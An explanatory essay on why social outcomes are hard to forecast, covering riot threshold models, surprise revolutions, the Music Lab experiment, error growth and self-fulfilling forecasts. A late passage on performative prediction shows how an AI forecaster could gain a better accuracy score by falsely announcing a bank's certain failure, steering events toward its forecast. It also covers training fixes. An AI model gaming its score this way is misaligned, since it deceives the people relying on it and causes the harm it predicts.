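Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, tried to forecast political unrest from slow-moving variables. In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, he predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He pointed to stagnating wages, a widening gap between rich and poor, a surplus of young people with advanced degrees, and rising public debt. He also thought that American violence peaked about every 50 years, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so the next peak would come around 2020.

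Turchin's model combines these pressures in a single index of political stress:

stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × weakness of the state

Each factor has measurable parts. Popular discontent, for example, rises when wages fall relative to the size of the economy and when many people are in their twenties. Because the factors multiply, stress stays low if any one of them is near zero and climbs steeply when all three rise together. Most of the inputs change slowly, so Turchin could project them from 2010 with some confidence.

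In 2020 Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast against an archive of events compiled from news reports and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other large Western European countries. Turchin deserves credit for naming the decade in print before it began and for basing the forecast on data that others can check.

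The success is nonetheless weak evidence for the theory. Turchin gave no probability and didn't say how much unrest would confirm the forecast. Suppose unrest had a 90% chance of rising over the decade if the theory was right and a 50% chance if it was wrong. The rise would then multiply the odds in the theory's favour by 1.8, so a reader who gave the theory a 10% chance in 2010 should now give it about 17%. Protests also increased in many countries that the forecast didn't cover, so a worldwide cause might explain the rise better than American wages do. Only three peaks support the 50-year cycle, and the fourth, expected around 1820, is missing.

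Even perfect forecasts of the inputs would leave unrest hard to predict, because no simple arithmetic connects the number of law graduates with the number of riots. Turchin had to estimate that connection from a handful of past crises. By contrast, a demographer who knows how many 20-year-olds there are can calculate roughly how many 40-year-olds there will be 20 years later.

### Why the successes succeed

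The best long-range forecasts are of large stocks, such as a country's adult population, that change through small yearly flows. If 1.5% of adults are replaced each year, almost three quarters of today's adults will still be there in 20 years, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the newcomers and still be roughly right about the whole population. Inertia alone isn't enough, because some things that rarely change can still change suddenly. Borders hardly ever move, yet experts forecasting them 25 years ahead had lost most of their advantage over the base rate. A border can change within a week after a century of stability, but a country can't gain a large number of 50-year-olds that quickly except by migration or conquest.

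Averaging over a large population also helps, because unpredictable differences between couples in whether they have a baby in a given year mostly cancel out. If South Korea's 254,300 births in 2025 had been independent chance events, the total would typically have varied by about 500, or 0.2%. But the official fertility forecast made two years earlier was 19% too low, an error nearly a hundred times as large as that variation.

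An error of that size arises when many couples change their plans together because they face the same house prices, subsidies or ideas about when to marry. Chance in individual families can't produce it. The UN's projections for 2000 had a milder version of this problem. Errors for individual countries partly cancelled out, but every projected world total was still too high, largely because fertility fell faster than expected in several countries at once.

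## Why are so many social outcomes hard to predict?

Individuals' unpredictable behavior mostly cancels out in a country's birth figures, but it doesn't when people respond to what others do. Someone who joins a protest or buys a book because others have makes the next person more likely to do the same, so one person's whim can affect what thousands of people do. Sociologists have studied this with simple models and with experiments that repeat the same small social situation several times from the same starting point.

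### A riot that depends on one person

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts alone by breaking a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

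If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference no survey could detect. Granovetter notes that newspapers would report that a crowd of radicals rioted in the first case, and that a lone troublemaker broke a window among solid citizens in the second.

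The general rule is

share rioting at the next step = share of people whose threshold is no higher than the share rioting now

and the riot stops growing when the two sides are equal. Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about six people riot. If it is just above 12.2, nearly everyone does. Near that point, even a forecaster who knew the average exactly would need an extremely precise measure of the spread.

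Chance also affects who turns up. Suppose a city's people have evenly spread thresholds for joining a riot, from 0% to 99% of the crowd, and crowds of 100 form at random. There is a 37% chance that a crowd contains nobody willing to start, and a further 14% chance that it contains one such person but nobody who would join a lone rioter. More than half of the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. Two identical cities could have very different histories, and someone comparing them afterwards would look for causes that don't exist.

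The number of riots may be easier to forecast than any particular riot. If each street incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one incident will probably not have one, but a city with ten incidents has a 65% chance of at least one. Granovetter suggested this was one reason American cities with larger black populations had more riots in the 1960s, since more incidents took place there.

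Real people don't follow thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small chance of acting against their threshold, about 3% on average, and let rioters drop out. At Granovetter's critical point, this surprisingly made crowds of 100 easier to predict. With exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of these crowds, and in the rest the riot died out. With a little randomness, every crowd ended up rioting, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was met and filled the gap that would have stopped the riot from spreading. Groups of ten remained hard to predict.

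However, randomness made other crowds less predictable. A crowd with too few instigators reliably stays quiet if everyone follows their threshold exactly. If people sometimes act out of character, a few accidental instigators can start an unexpected riot. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this may help explain surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. But both papers are about imaginary crowds, and neither measured the thresholds of real people.

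### Revolutions that surprised the revolutionaries

A forecaster could ask the people in Granovetter's square for their thresholds, but under a dictatorship they would have good reason to lie. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) bases a theory of revolution on the difference between what people would say in a secret ballot and what they say in public.

One citizen hardly affects who governs, so in Kuran's model people choose sides for personal reasons. They gain from standing with a large group and suffer from pretending to believe what they don't. Suppose the gain from backing a side equals the share of people already backing it, and the comfort of being honest equals how much the person privately agrees with that side. Then someone whose private wish for change is *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, will join the opposition once the share of people publicly backing it passes 1 − *x*.

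Suppose everyone in a country privately opposes the government, but nobody will do so openly until 20% of the population already does. The government would lose a secret ballot badly, yet it looks secure because nobody protests. If some accident leads slightly more than 20% to protest, everyone else follows.

Kuran collected evidence that three revolutions surprised even the people best placed to predict them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, the CIA called Iran an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would fall. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. Early in 1917 Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see the coming revolution in Russia. The French revolution of 1789 surprised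 Louis XVI, who thought the middle class was his strongest source of support.

That paper appeared in April 1989, so Kuran can't have fitted the theory to the revolutions in eastern Europe later that year, though he didn't forecast them either. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) argued that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communism had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Some governments collected information about private opinion but restricted access to it. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a warning to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

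Kuran also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once a government falls, people who had kept quiet voice their grievances, and historians can use those grievances to support almost any theory of why it fell. He predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world, a claim he repeated in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995).

The evidence doesn't show how often that happens, because Kuran deliberately studied revolutions that nobody expected. He compares this to medical research on why apparently healthy people die of heart attacks. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argues from surveys carried out in 1990 that East German protesters in 1989 had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, the first protesters were less discouraged by the government's apparent strength than Kuran's account suggests. But the protesters were surveyed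 after the government had fallen, and they may have remembered being more hopeful than they were. Neither account gives forecasters a way to tell in advance whether a quiet country is close to revolt.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

Nobody can rerun 1989 to see whether the Berlin Wall would fall again, but researchers can run a small cultural market several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the others at random among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

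Different songs won in different worlds, even though every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and drew its visitors from the same pool. Popularity therefore didn't depend on the songs alone. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (The New York Times, 2007), Watts gives the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th out of 48 songs among people choosing independently, but first in one of the worlds and 40th in another.

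The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and in the second they appeared in a list with the most downloaded at the top. Visitors copied each other more in the second, where they had almost a 50% chance of listening to the song that was currently most downloaded, compared with about 20% in the first. The hits were also bigger, and the difference in a song's success from one world to another grew by about half, although that increase fell just short of statistical significance.

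Watts concludes that reliable hit prediction is impossible no matter how much anyone knows. Information about what people like still improves predictions a lot, though it leaves half of the top songs unaccounted for. A song that ranked in the top five among independent listeners had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five in a group where people could see the download counts, compared with about 10% for a song picked at random. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, and failure was easier to predict than success.

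Songs' average ranks were far more predictable than their ranks in individual worlds. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, averaged each song's rank across the eight worlds of each experiment. The averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. A forecaster could therefore have predicted a song's average success across many histories quite accurately, but a record company releases a song in only one history.

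Salganik and Watts also repeated the second version with 2,930 older and more international visitors. The correlation with the earlier averages fell to 0.52, because these listeners had different tastes. Copying still made success less predictable, but apparently by less. These visitors listened to about twice as many songs each, which may have kept good songs from going unnoticed.

The researchers expect copying to be stronger in real markets than in the experiment, because real markets have advertising, critics and friends who recommend things. But record companies can pay to promote a song until it succeeds, which may make some hits easier to predict.

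### Which party takes which side

Early chance can also decide what political parties disagree about. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 4,581 Americans across two experiments. *The marginal majority effect*, a later study that reused the data, describes the procedure. Participants said whether they were Democrats or Republicans and whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. Those in eight of the worlds saw a coloured message showing which party's supporters had so far agreed more with each statement, while those in two control worlds did not.

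The parties disagreed much more when people could see which side their own party was on, but which side each party took often depended on the world. Republicans in one world adopted positions that Democrats opposed, while in another the sides were reversed.

Suppose that 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would agree with a statement if they saw no message about which party agrees more. Suppose also that the message raises agreement by 8 points in the party it shows as agreeing more and lowers it by 8 points in the other. If a few early Republicans happen to agree and the message shows Republicans ahead, Republican agreement rises to 53% and Democratic agreement falls to 47%. The message is now true and will probably stay true. If the message moves people by only 3 points, Republicans reach 48% and Democrats are still at 52%, so the message soon changes back and the early accident has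 no lasting effect.

The second case limits what the experiment shows about politics, because a few unusual early answers can't reverse strong views that a party's supporters already hold. The design also made early chance unusually powerful. The message left out the size of the gap, so a lead of one percentage point had the same effect as a landslide. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* uses a mathematical model of hostility between parties and similarly finds that a few people changing their minds can split an evenly divided population along party lines. But if both parties start out leaning the same way, the majority party's members can't all end up on the less popular side.

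A political scientist might therefore forecast with some confidence that the parties will disagree about a new technology in ten years, but have little idea which will favour it.

### How fast do small errors grow?

Even without copying, a forecaster never knows the present exactly, and in some systems a small initial error grows at a compound rate. If errors double every *d* years,

error after t years = initial error × 2^(t ÷ d)

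and the forecast stays usable until the error reaches the largest size the user can accept:

horizon = d × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 1%, the error doubles every six months, and the user can tolerate an error of 30%. The error can double almost five times before the forecast becomes useless, which gives a horizon of about 2.5 years. Halving the initial error allows one more doubling, so it adds only six months. The table shows the horizon in years for other values.

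| Errors double every | Initial error 1% | Initial error 0.5% | Initial error 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 2 years | 9.8 | 11.8 | 23.1 |
| 5 years | 24.5 | 29.5 | 57.8 |

With a six-month doubling time, measuring the present a hundred times more accurately still leaves the horizon under six years. The doubling time matters far more, but all three values in the table are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured one for a society. Meteorologists can estimate the doubling time for weather by running a trusted model from two slightly different starting points and seeing how quickly the forecasts separate, but there is no equally trusted model of a society. The Music Lab worlds come closer to the experiment needed, but they show how far apart worlds that started out identical ended up, not how fast errors doubled.

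It isn't clear that errors in social forecasts usually grow by repeated doubling. In the UN's population projections for individual countries, the average error at 30 years was only about three and a half times the error at five. Independent yearly shocks would have made it about 2.4 times as large, because they partly cancel, and a constant mistake in the growth rate would have made it roughly six times as large. The actual increase falls between the two, far below what an error that doubled every few months would produce. Even in Granovetter's example of two crowds in a square, the difference between the crowds grows by one person at a time.

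Xu and colleagues point out that interactions can dampen a disturbance as well as amplify it, so we may be able to work out how a system usually responds but not how strongly it will respond to a particular event. Errors probably have no single doubling time across a society. Rumours in a bank run may spread within hours, while an error in the number of 40-year-olds hardly grows.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

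The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to doubt long-range forecasts in his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know. It follows that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge.

The second step is the important one. Anyone who could state today exactly what a chemist will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. Popper thought a calculating machine couldn't predict its own future results either, because it would have to work them out first.

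Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a future discovery, but not forecasting that someone will make it. In 1967 Kahn and Wiener could expect satellites to broadcast directly to people's homes without knowing how to build the equipment. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 didn't need to know the proof of any famous conjecture to estimate when AI would find one. Their median answer was 28 years too late, but they misjudged the pace of progress, which Popper's argument doesn't make unpredictable.

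As Popper would point out, a trend in discoveries is not a law of nature and can stop at any time. The decline in implicit bias did stop. But a forecaster can still use a trend if it predicts better than the alternatives, and can give a range in case it stops.

Popper also accepted that social scientists can make some predictions, such as what will happen to an economy under stated conditions. New knowledge often takes decades to affect slow-moving variables, so it was unlikely to change the number of South Koreans over 65 in 2022 by much. Unknown discoveries have far more time to matter over a century. A population forecast made in 1926 could not have included antibiotics, because nobody knew what they were.

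### How much of the error can anyone remove?

These mechanisms explain why some error is bound to remain, but not how much. One way to find out is to give many researchers the same detailed data and see how accurate the best predictions are.

Salganik and many colleagues reported the best-known attempt, the Fragile Families Challenge, in 2020. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15 for children from more than 4,000 American families. Most of the children were born to unmarried parents in large cities around 2000. The teams had almost 13,000 variables collected between birth and age nine, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

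The organisers measured accuracy with R², which is skill calculated from squared errors, with the average outcome as the baseline. The best R² was about 0.23 for material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills, and 0.19 for school grades. It was at most 0.06 for the other four outcomes, which were the child's perseverance, eviction, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training.

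R² is based on squared errors, which makes these results look better than they are. An R² of 0.23 means that the typical error was only about 12% smaller than if the team had predicted the average for every family, and an R² of 0.06 means that it was about 3% smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

For rare events, however, a forecast with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose half of all families have a 2% chance of eviction and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who knew which group each family was in would have an R² of only about 0.03, even though one group's risk is five times the other's. That forecast would help a charity decide where to send help.

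Ian Lundberg and colleagues tried to find out where the errors came from. For a study published in 2024, they interviewed 40 of the families and combined what they learned with a standard way of dividing up prediction error:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error here comes from events after the last survey, factors left off the questionnaire, and factors that were measured poorly. Learning error arises when a model doesn't make the best use of the data, either because it has the wrong form or because it has too few examples to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

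Catt stresses that the irreducible part of the error depends on what information the forecaster has. A child's teacher might be able to reduce error that someone with only the survey could not. The Fragile Families results therefore don't establish a firm limit on what anyone could have known about these children when they were nine.

The results don't even show how well the survey data could predict outcomes at best. The teams could learn from only about 2,000 families, far fewer than the number of variables, so a larger study might have revealed patterns they missed. But the teams tended to make similar errors about the same families, whatever methods they used, which suggests the missing information mattered more than the choice of model.

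A shortage of examples can't be the main reason that the spread of Twitter posts is hard to predict. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Watts and colleagues had an enormous amount of data about users, their posts and how well their earlier posts had done. Yet their best models explained less than half of the variation in how widely posts spread.

Martin and colleagues then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network. Predictions could be much more accurate when every post was equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing. Small differences in appeal, or a little uncertainty about it, reduced accuracy to about the level they had found on Twitter. The simulation supports the idea that the limit on accuracy comes from the spreading process itself, but the numbers depend on how closely the artificial network resembles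 the real one.

These ceilings may rise, since a poor score by the best available method shows only that the true ceiling is at least that high. The Fragile Families teams had no tax records and no daily contact with the children, and they worked before the latest AI forecasters existed, which may predict more accurately from the same data. The Forecasting Collaborative's teams also did better with newer data.

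Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet when the forecaster needs it, though. Before the first visitor arrived at a Music Lab world, nobody could know which songs the early visitors would choose. After a few hundred visits, those choices were shown on the screen, and copying, which had made the winner hard to predict, now helped keep it ahead. In East Germany, mass protests in Leipzig gave observers about a month's notice before the Berlin Wall opened.

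## What happens when a forecast changes what people do?

Visitors to Music Lab chose different songs once they could see what others had chosen. People also react to predictions of what others will do, and if enough of them react, the prediction changes the outcome. Such a self-affecting forecast can come true, or fail, because people believed it.

### Bank runs and heeded warnings

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank was sound, but a rumour spread that it was about to fail. Depositors queued to withdraw their money, the queue alarmed other depositors, and the bank collapsed. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. This problem doesn't arise in astronomy, where predictions about Halley's comet have no effect on its orbit.

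If a rumour that a bank is failing sets off a run and the bank collapses, whoever started the rumour can point to the collapse as proof of having been right. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, explains why such cases are hard to identify afterwards. Some banks fail because of a run and others because they were already insolvent, and the worried depositors turn out to be right in both cases. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the bank would still have failed if depositors had believed it was sound.

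Researchers can test this when they can change beliefs at random. For example, they can tell teachers that a few randomly chosen pupils have unusual potential, then compare those pupils' results with the other pupils' at the end of the year. Economic historians can't do that with the banks of the 1930s, so they check whether a bank's failure could have been predicted from its earlier accounts. If it couldn't, they suspect that a run caused it.

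Merton mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which can lead to drastic public health measures that stop it spreading.

When people act on a warning and prevent what it predicted, the forecast looks bad. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten outbreaks an 80% chance of becoming an epidemic, and eight would do so if nobody acted. If officials ignore the warnings, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.16. If they act and only two epidemics follow, the same forecasts score 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from giving every outbreak a 50% chance. A forecaster who underestimated the danger and gave every outbreak a 20% chance would then score 0.16.

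Criticism can discourage people from taking precautions. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, describes a ship's captain whose precautions usually prove unnecessary. People criticise the captain because the ship is late, and the captain may then take too few precautions on later voyages. Forecasters have a similar reason to stop issuing warnings if they lose reputation whenever people act on them.

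A forecaster can excuse a false alarm by saying that people listened and prevented the outcome. Forecasters can avoid this dispute by publishing conditional forecasts in advance, such as an 80% chance of an epidemic if officials do nothing and a 20% chance if they close schools. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored.

People have more time to react to a long-range forecast. South Korea's government, for example, has more than 70 years to try to change the population projected for 2100. By contrast, no policy can change how many South Koreans were born in 1990, so reactions to a forecast of the number of 60-year-olds in 2050 are unlikely to make it wrong.

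### The forecast that survives publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so would be wrong. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction.

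Suppose a candidate would get 46% of the vote if a pollster published a forecast of 50%. Some voters like to back a winner, so every point above or below 50% in the published forecast moves the result by 0.2 points in the same direction:

final share = 46% + 0.2 × (published share − 50%)

If the pollster publishes 46%, the candidate gets 45.2%. Setting the final share equal to the published share and solving shows that a forecast of 45% comes true, because publishing it costs the candidate one point and leaves 45%. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. If voters preferred underdogs instead, changing the 0.2 to −0.2, the fixed point would be about 46.7%.

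*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a general proof that if an outcome stays within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. The proof can be drawn as a square with the published share along the bottom, the final share up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point comes true.

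However, that forecast may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. If half the voters ignore the pollster, the 0.2 becomes 0.1 and the fixed point moves from 45% to about 45.6%. A pollster who published 45% would then miss by only half a point, but the mistake is more serious when people react strongly.

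Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Reactions can also change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a candidate's supporters get complacent and stay home if the forecast is 50% or more, so the candidate gets 48%. If the forecast is below 50%, they turn out and the candidate gets 52%. Then no published forecast can be right. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the sociologist Richard Henshel thought continuous reactions were so unrealistic that the 1954 result rarely applies. That seems too strong for elections, where thousands of voters with slightly different thresholds would make the overall reaction more gradual. His view is more plausible when a single official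 acts once a forecast passes a set level.

When people copy each other, there may be several different forecasts that could each come true if published. For example, a forecast that nobody will withdraw money from a bank can come true, and so can a forecast that everyone will. Palacio-Vera shows that in such cases a public forecast can be correct if everyone believes it, even though nobody could have predicted the outcome privately. The forecaster chose the outcome by publishing that forecast, so being right is not evidence of foresight.

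Drivers trying to avoid traffic are easier to forecast because they do the opposite of what they expect others to do. In Palacio-Vera's model, traffic settles at a level that doesn't depend on what anyone first expected, if drivers correct only part of their error each time. A forecaster who predicts that level will eventually be right, even without knowing how many drivers believed the forecast.

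### When the forecaster is a model

Machine-learning systems make forecasts about individuals, and their developers routinely retrain them on what happened next. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such cases. In ordinary machine learning, a model tries to fit a fixed population. In their theory the data depend on which model the bank uses, so there are two different ways for a model to be good:

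- A model is *stable* if no other model would fit the resulting data better. Retraining on those data gives the same model back.
- A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest error once each possible model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Their coin-tossing example can be adapted to loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants. If it predicts a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group default. A higher prediction leads to higher interest, so each 10 percentage points above 50% adds one point to the default rate, and each 10 below 50% removes one. The table gives the riskier group's figures, and the safer group's are the mirror image.

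| Model | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The optimal model, meaning the most accurate one, exaggerates the risk. It still has the lowest error because its extreme predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual defaults easier to predict. But it is worse for the riskier borrowers. A bank that wanted fewer of them to default would charge them less interest than either model implies.

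Retraining works well in this example. The bank's predictions go from 70% to 72%, then 72.2%, and each round removes nine tenths of the remaining distance to the stable model. In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the measure of error is smooth and curves steeply enough around its minimum, and

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

where ε is how far the data move when the model changes, β is how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of the error, and γ is how steeply the error curves. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, where the outcome jumps to whichever extreme the model didn't predict, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

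When people react weakly, the stable and optimal models are close together, as they are for the loans. In other cases they can be far apart, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. The optimal model is also harder to recognise. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a bank can use its own data alone to check whether its model is stable, but to check whether the model is optimal, it would need to know what would have happened under every other model.

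Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when people react strongly enough to push ε × β ÷ γ even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as some problems in game theory that probably can't be solved efficiently.

Randomising avoids this difficulty. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. In the election with complacent supporters, a pollster could publish 49.9% or 50.1% with equal probability. The results would be 52% and 48% respectively, so forecasts and results would both average 50%. This is a rather weak form of accuracy, because each forecast would still miss by about two points.

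*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer trials to find a stable random mixture of models. Halving the tolerable error adds a fixed number of trials with this method, whereas it multiplied the total with earlier ones. The paper's example is a social media platform that can introduce a new model a few dozen times a year. A country that holds a presidential election every four years would need more than a century to run that many trials, and its voters would have changed long before then.

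### How much do published polls matter?

Experiments on opinion polls show at least which way voters react. In the survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, people who learned that a party was gaining support became more likely to vote for it. There was weaker evidence that people deserted a party when they learned it was losing support, and no evidence that they rallied to it out of sympathy. The pattern was the same for large and small parties.

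In an experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that party supporters were less likely to back a candidate who was far behind, especially if they often discussed their vote with others. But *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) suggests that some voters move towards trailing parties out of a concern for fairness, while those who move towards leading parties are using a mental shortcut.

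A survey experiment measures what people say just after reading one poll. Voters in a real campaign see many polls and talk to each other for weeks, so the effect could be smaller or larger. All three studies are about which candidate people support, but a forecast could also change an election by persuading one side's supporters that they don't need to vote.

### One adviser for everyone

Morgenstern saw that a single dominant forecast affects events more than several competing ones do. An AI system that advises hundreds of millions of people could have this larger effect on many subjects at once.

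Shared forecasts can help people coordinate. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster study players who repeatedly choose their best action given the same calibrated public forecast. Over time, their choices settle into a mixture of Nash equilibria, situations where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

An equilibrium is not always a good outcome, though. Suppose 1,000 cars leave a concert. The main road takes 30 minutes however busy it is, and a country road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. If a navigation app tells everyone that the country road takes 20 minutes and they all use it, it takes 40. If 500 cars use each road, both take 30 minutes, and a forecast of 30 minutes comes true. If only 250 cars took the country road, the average trip would fall to just under 29 minutes. But the country road would then take 25 minutes,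 and drivers who saw forecasts for both roads would switch to it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a company's ability to change people's behaviour through its algorithm *performative power*. In a simple model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalising its predictions increases it. Two companies with interchangeable services have none, because users can leave. Competition may limit this power less among AI advisers. If rival systems learn from similar data and make the same forecasts, users who switch will still act on the same forecast as everyone else.

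A forecaster that influences outcomes can also improve its score without knowing more. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 30% plus half of whatever probability an AI system publishes. If the system publishes 60%, the chance is also 60%, and the system's expected Brier score is 0.24. If it publishes 100%, the chance rises to 80% and the expected score improves to 0.20. The system gets its best expected score by announcing that the bank will certainly fail, even though this is false and makes failure more likely.

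This example shows an incentive to steer events, but whether a system learns to act on it depends on its training. A system that practises on questions whose outcomes are already settled can't affect the answers, so it gains nothing by steering. The danger arises when developers reward it for the accuracy of forecasts that people read and act on before the outcome is known. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. He finds it "not wholly reassuring" that the most powerful companies control such systems.

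Developers could score a forecasting system only on a random sample of forecasts that nobody sees. That would remove the reward for steering outcomes toward its forecasts, and comparing what happens after hidden and published forecasts would show how much publication changes outcomes. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Hiding forecasts gives up some influence in order to learn more. But few health officials would agree to withhold a random tenth of their epidemic warnings.

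*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses another approach, which is to train the system as if its forecasts had no effect on events. Training then doesn't reward exaggeration, and the system should arrive at a fixed point, which for the bank is 60%. That forecast is honest, but publishing it makes the bank twice as likely to fail as publishing 0% would. Accuracy scores can't determine whether an honest forecast is worth the added risk of failure.

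## Can the distant effects of a policy be forecast?

The effect of a policy is the difference between what will happen with it and what will happen without it, so most policy decisions need a forecast of each. An official deciding whether to publish a warning about a bank, for example, needs to predict what will happen with and without the warning. In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal, the economist David Rhys Bernard calls a prediction of the difference an "impact" forecast. Most research on forecasting has tested "state" forecasts, which only predict what the world will be like.

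### Only one of the two futures happens

Suppose two forecasters both give a city a 70% chance of reducing truancy if it opens youth clubs. One thinks the chance without the clubs is 60%, and the other thinks it is 20%. They disagree about whether the clubs are worth opening, but if the city opens them, both forecasters will get the same score. Their forecasts for the city without clubs can't be scored, because nobody will see how much truancy it would have had.

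Skill at forecasting trends isn't enough to forecast the effects of a policy. South Korea's statisticians forecast the share of people aged 65 and over almost perfectly 12 years ahead. Suppose the government had also asked them how many more people would work if it raised the pension age by two years. They could have said how many people the change would affect, but not how many of those people would keep working or live on their savings instead, because data on births and deaths don't show that. A long record of employment among people in their sixties wouldn't be enough either if the pension age had never changed during that time.

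Even an accurate conditional forecast can give the wrong answer about cause and effect. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, imagines someone in 2025 asking whether the American economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a recession is on its way, and that the result of the election makes no difference to the economy:

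| | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Recession on its way | 80% | 70% |
| No recession on its way | 40% | 10% |

The correct conditional forecasts are then a 44% chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win and a 21% chance if they lose. But a voter would be entirely wrong to treat the difference as the effect of voting Democrat.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* has the same limitation. It asked economists, AI company employees and others what would happen to the American economy if AI progress were "rapid", and the experts expected substantial effects. If rapid progress comes, researchers can score those forecasts, but they won't know how the economy would have done without it.

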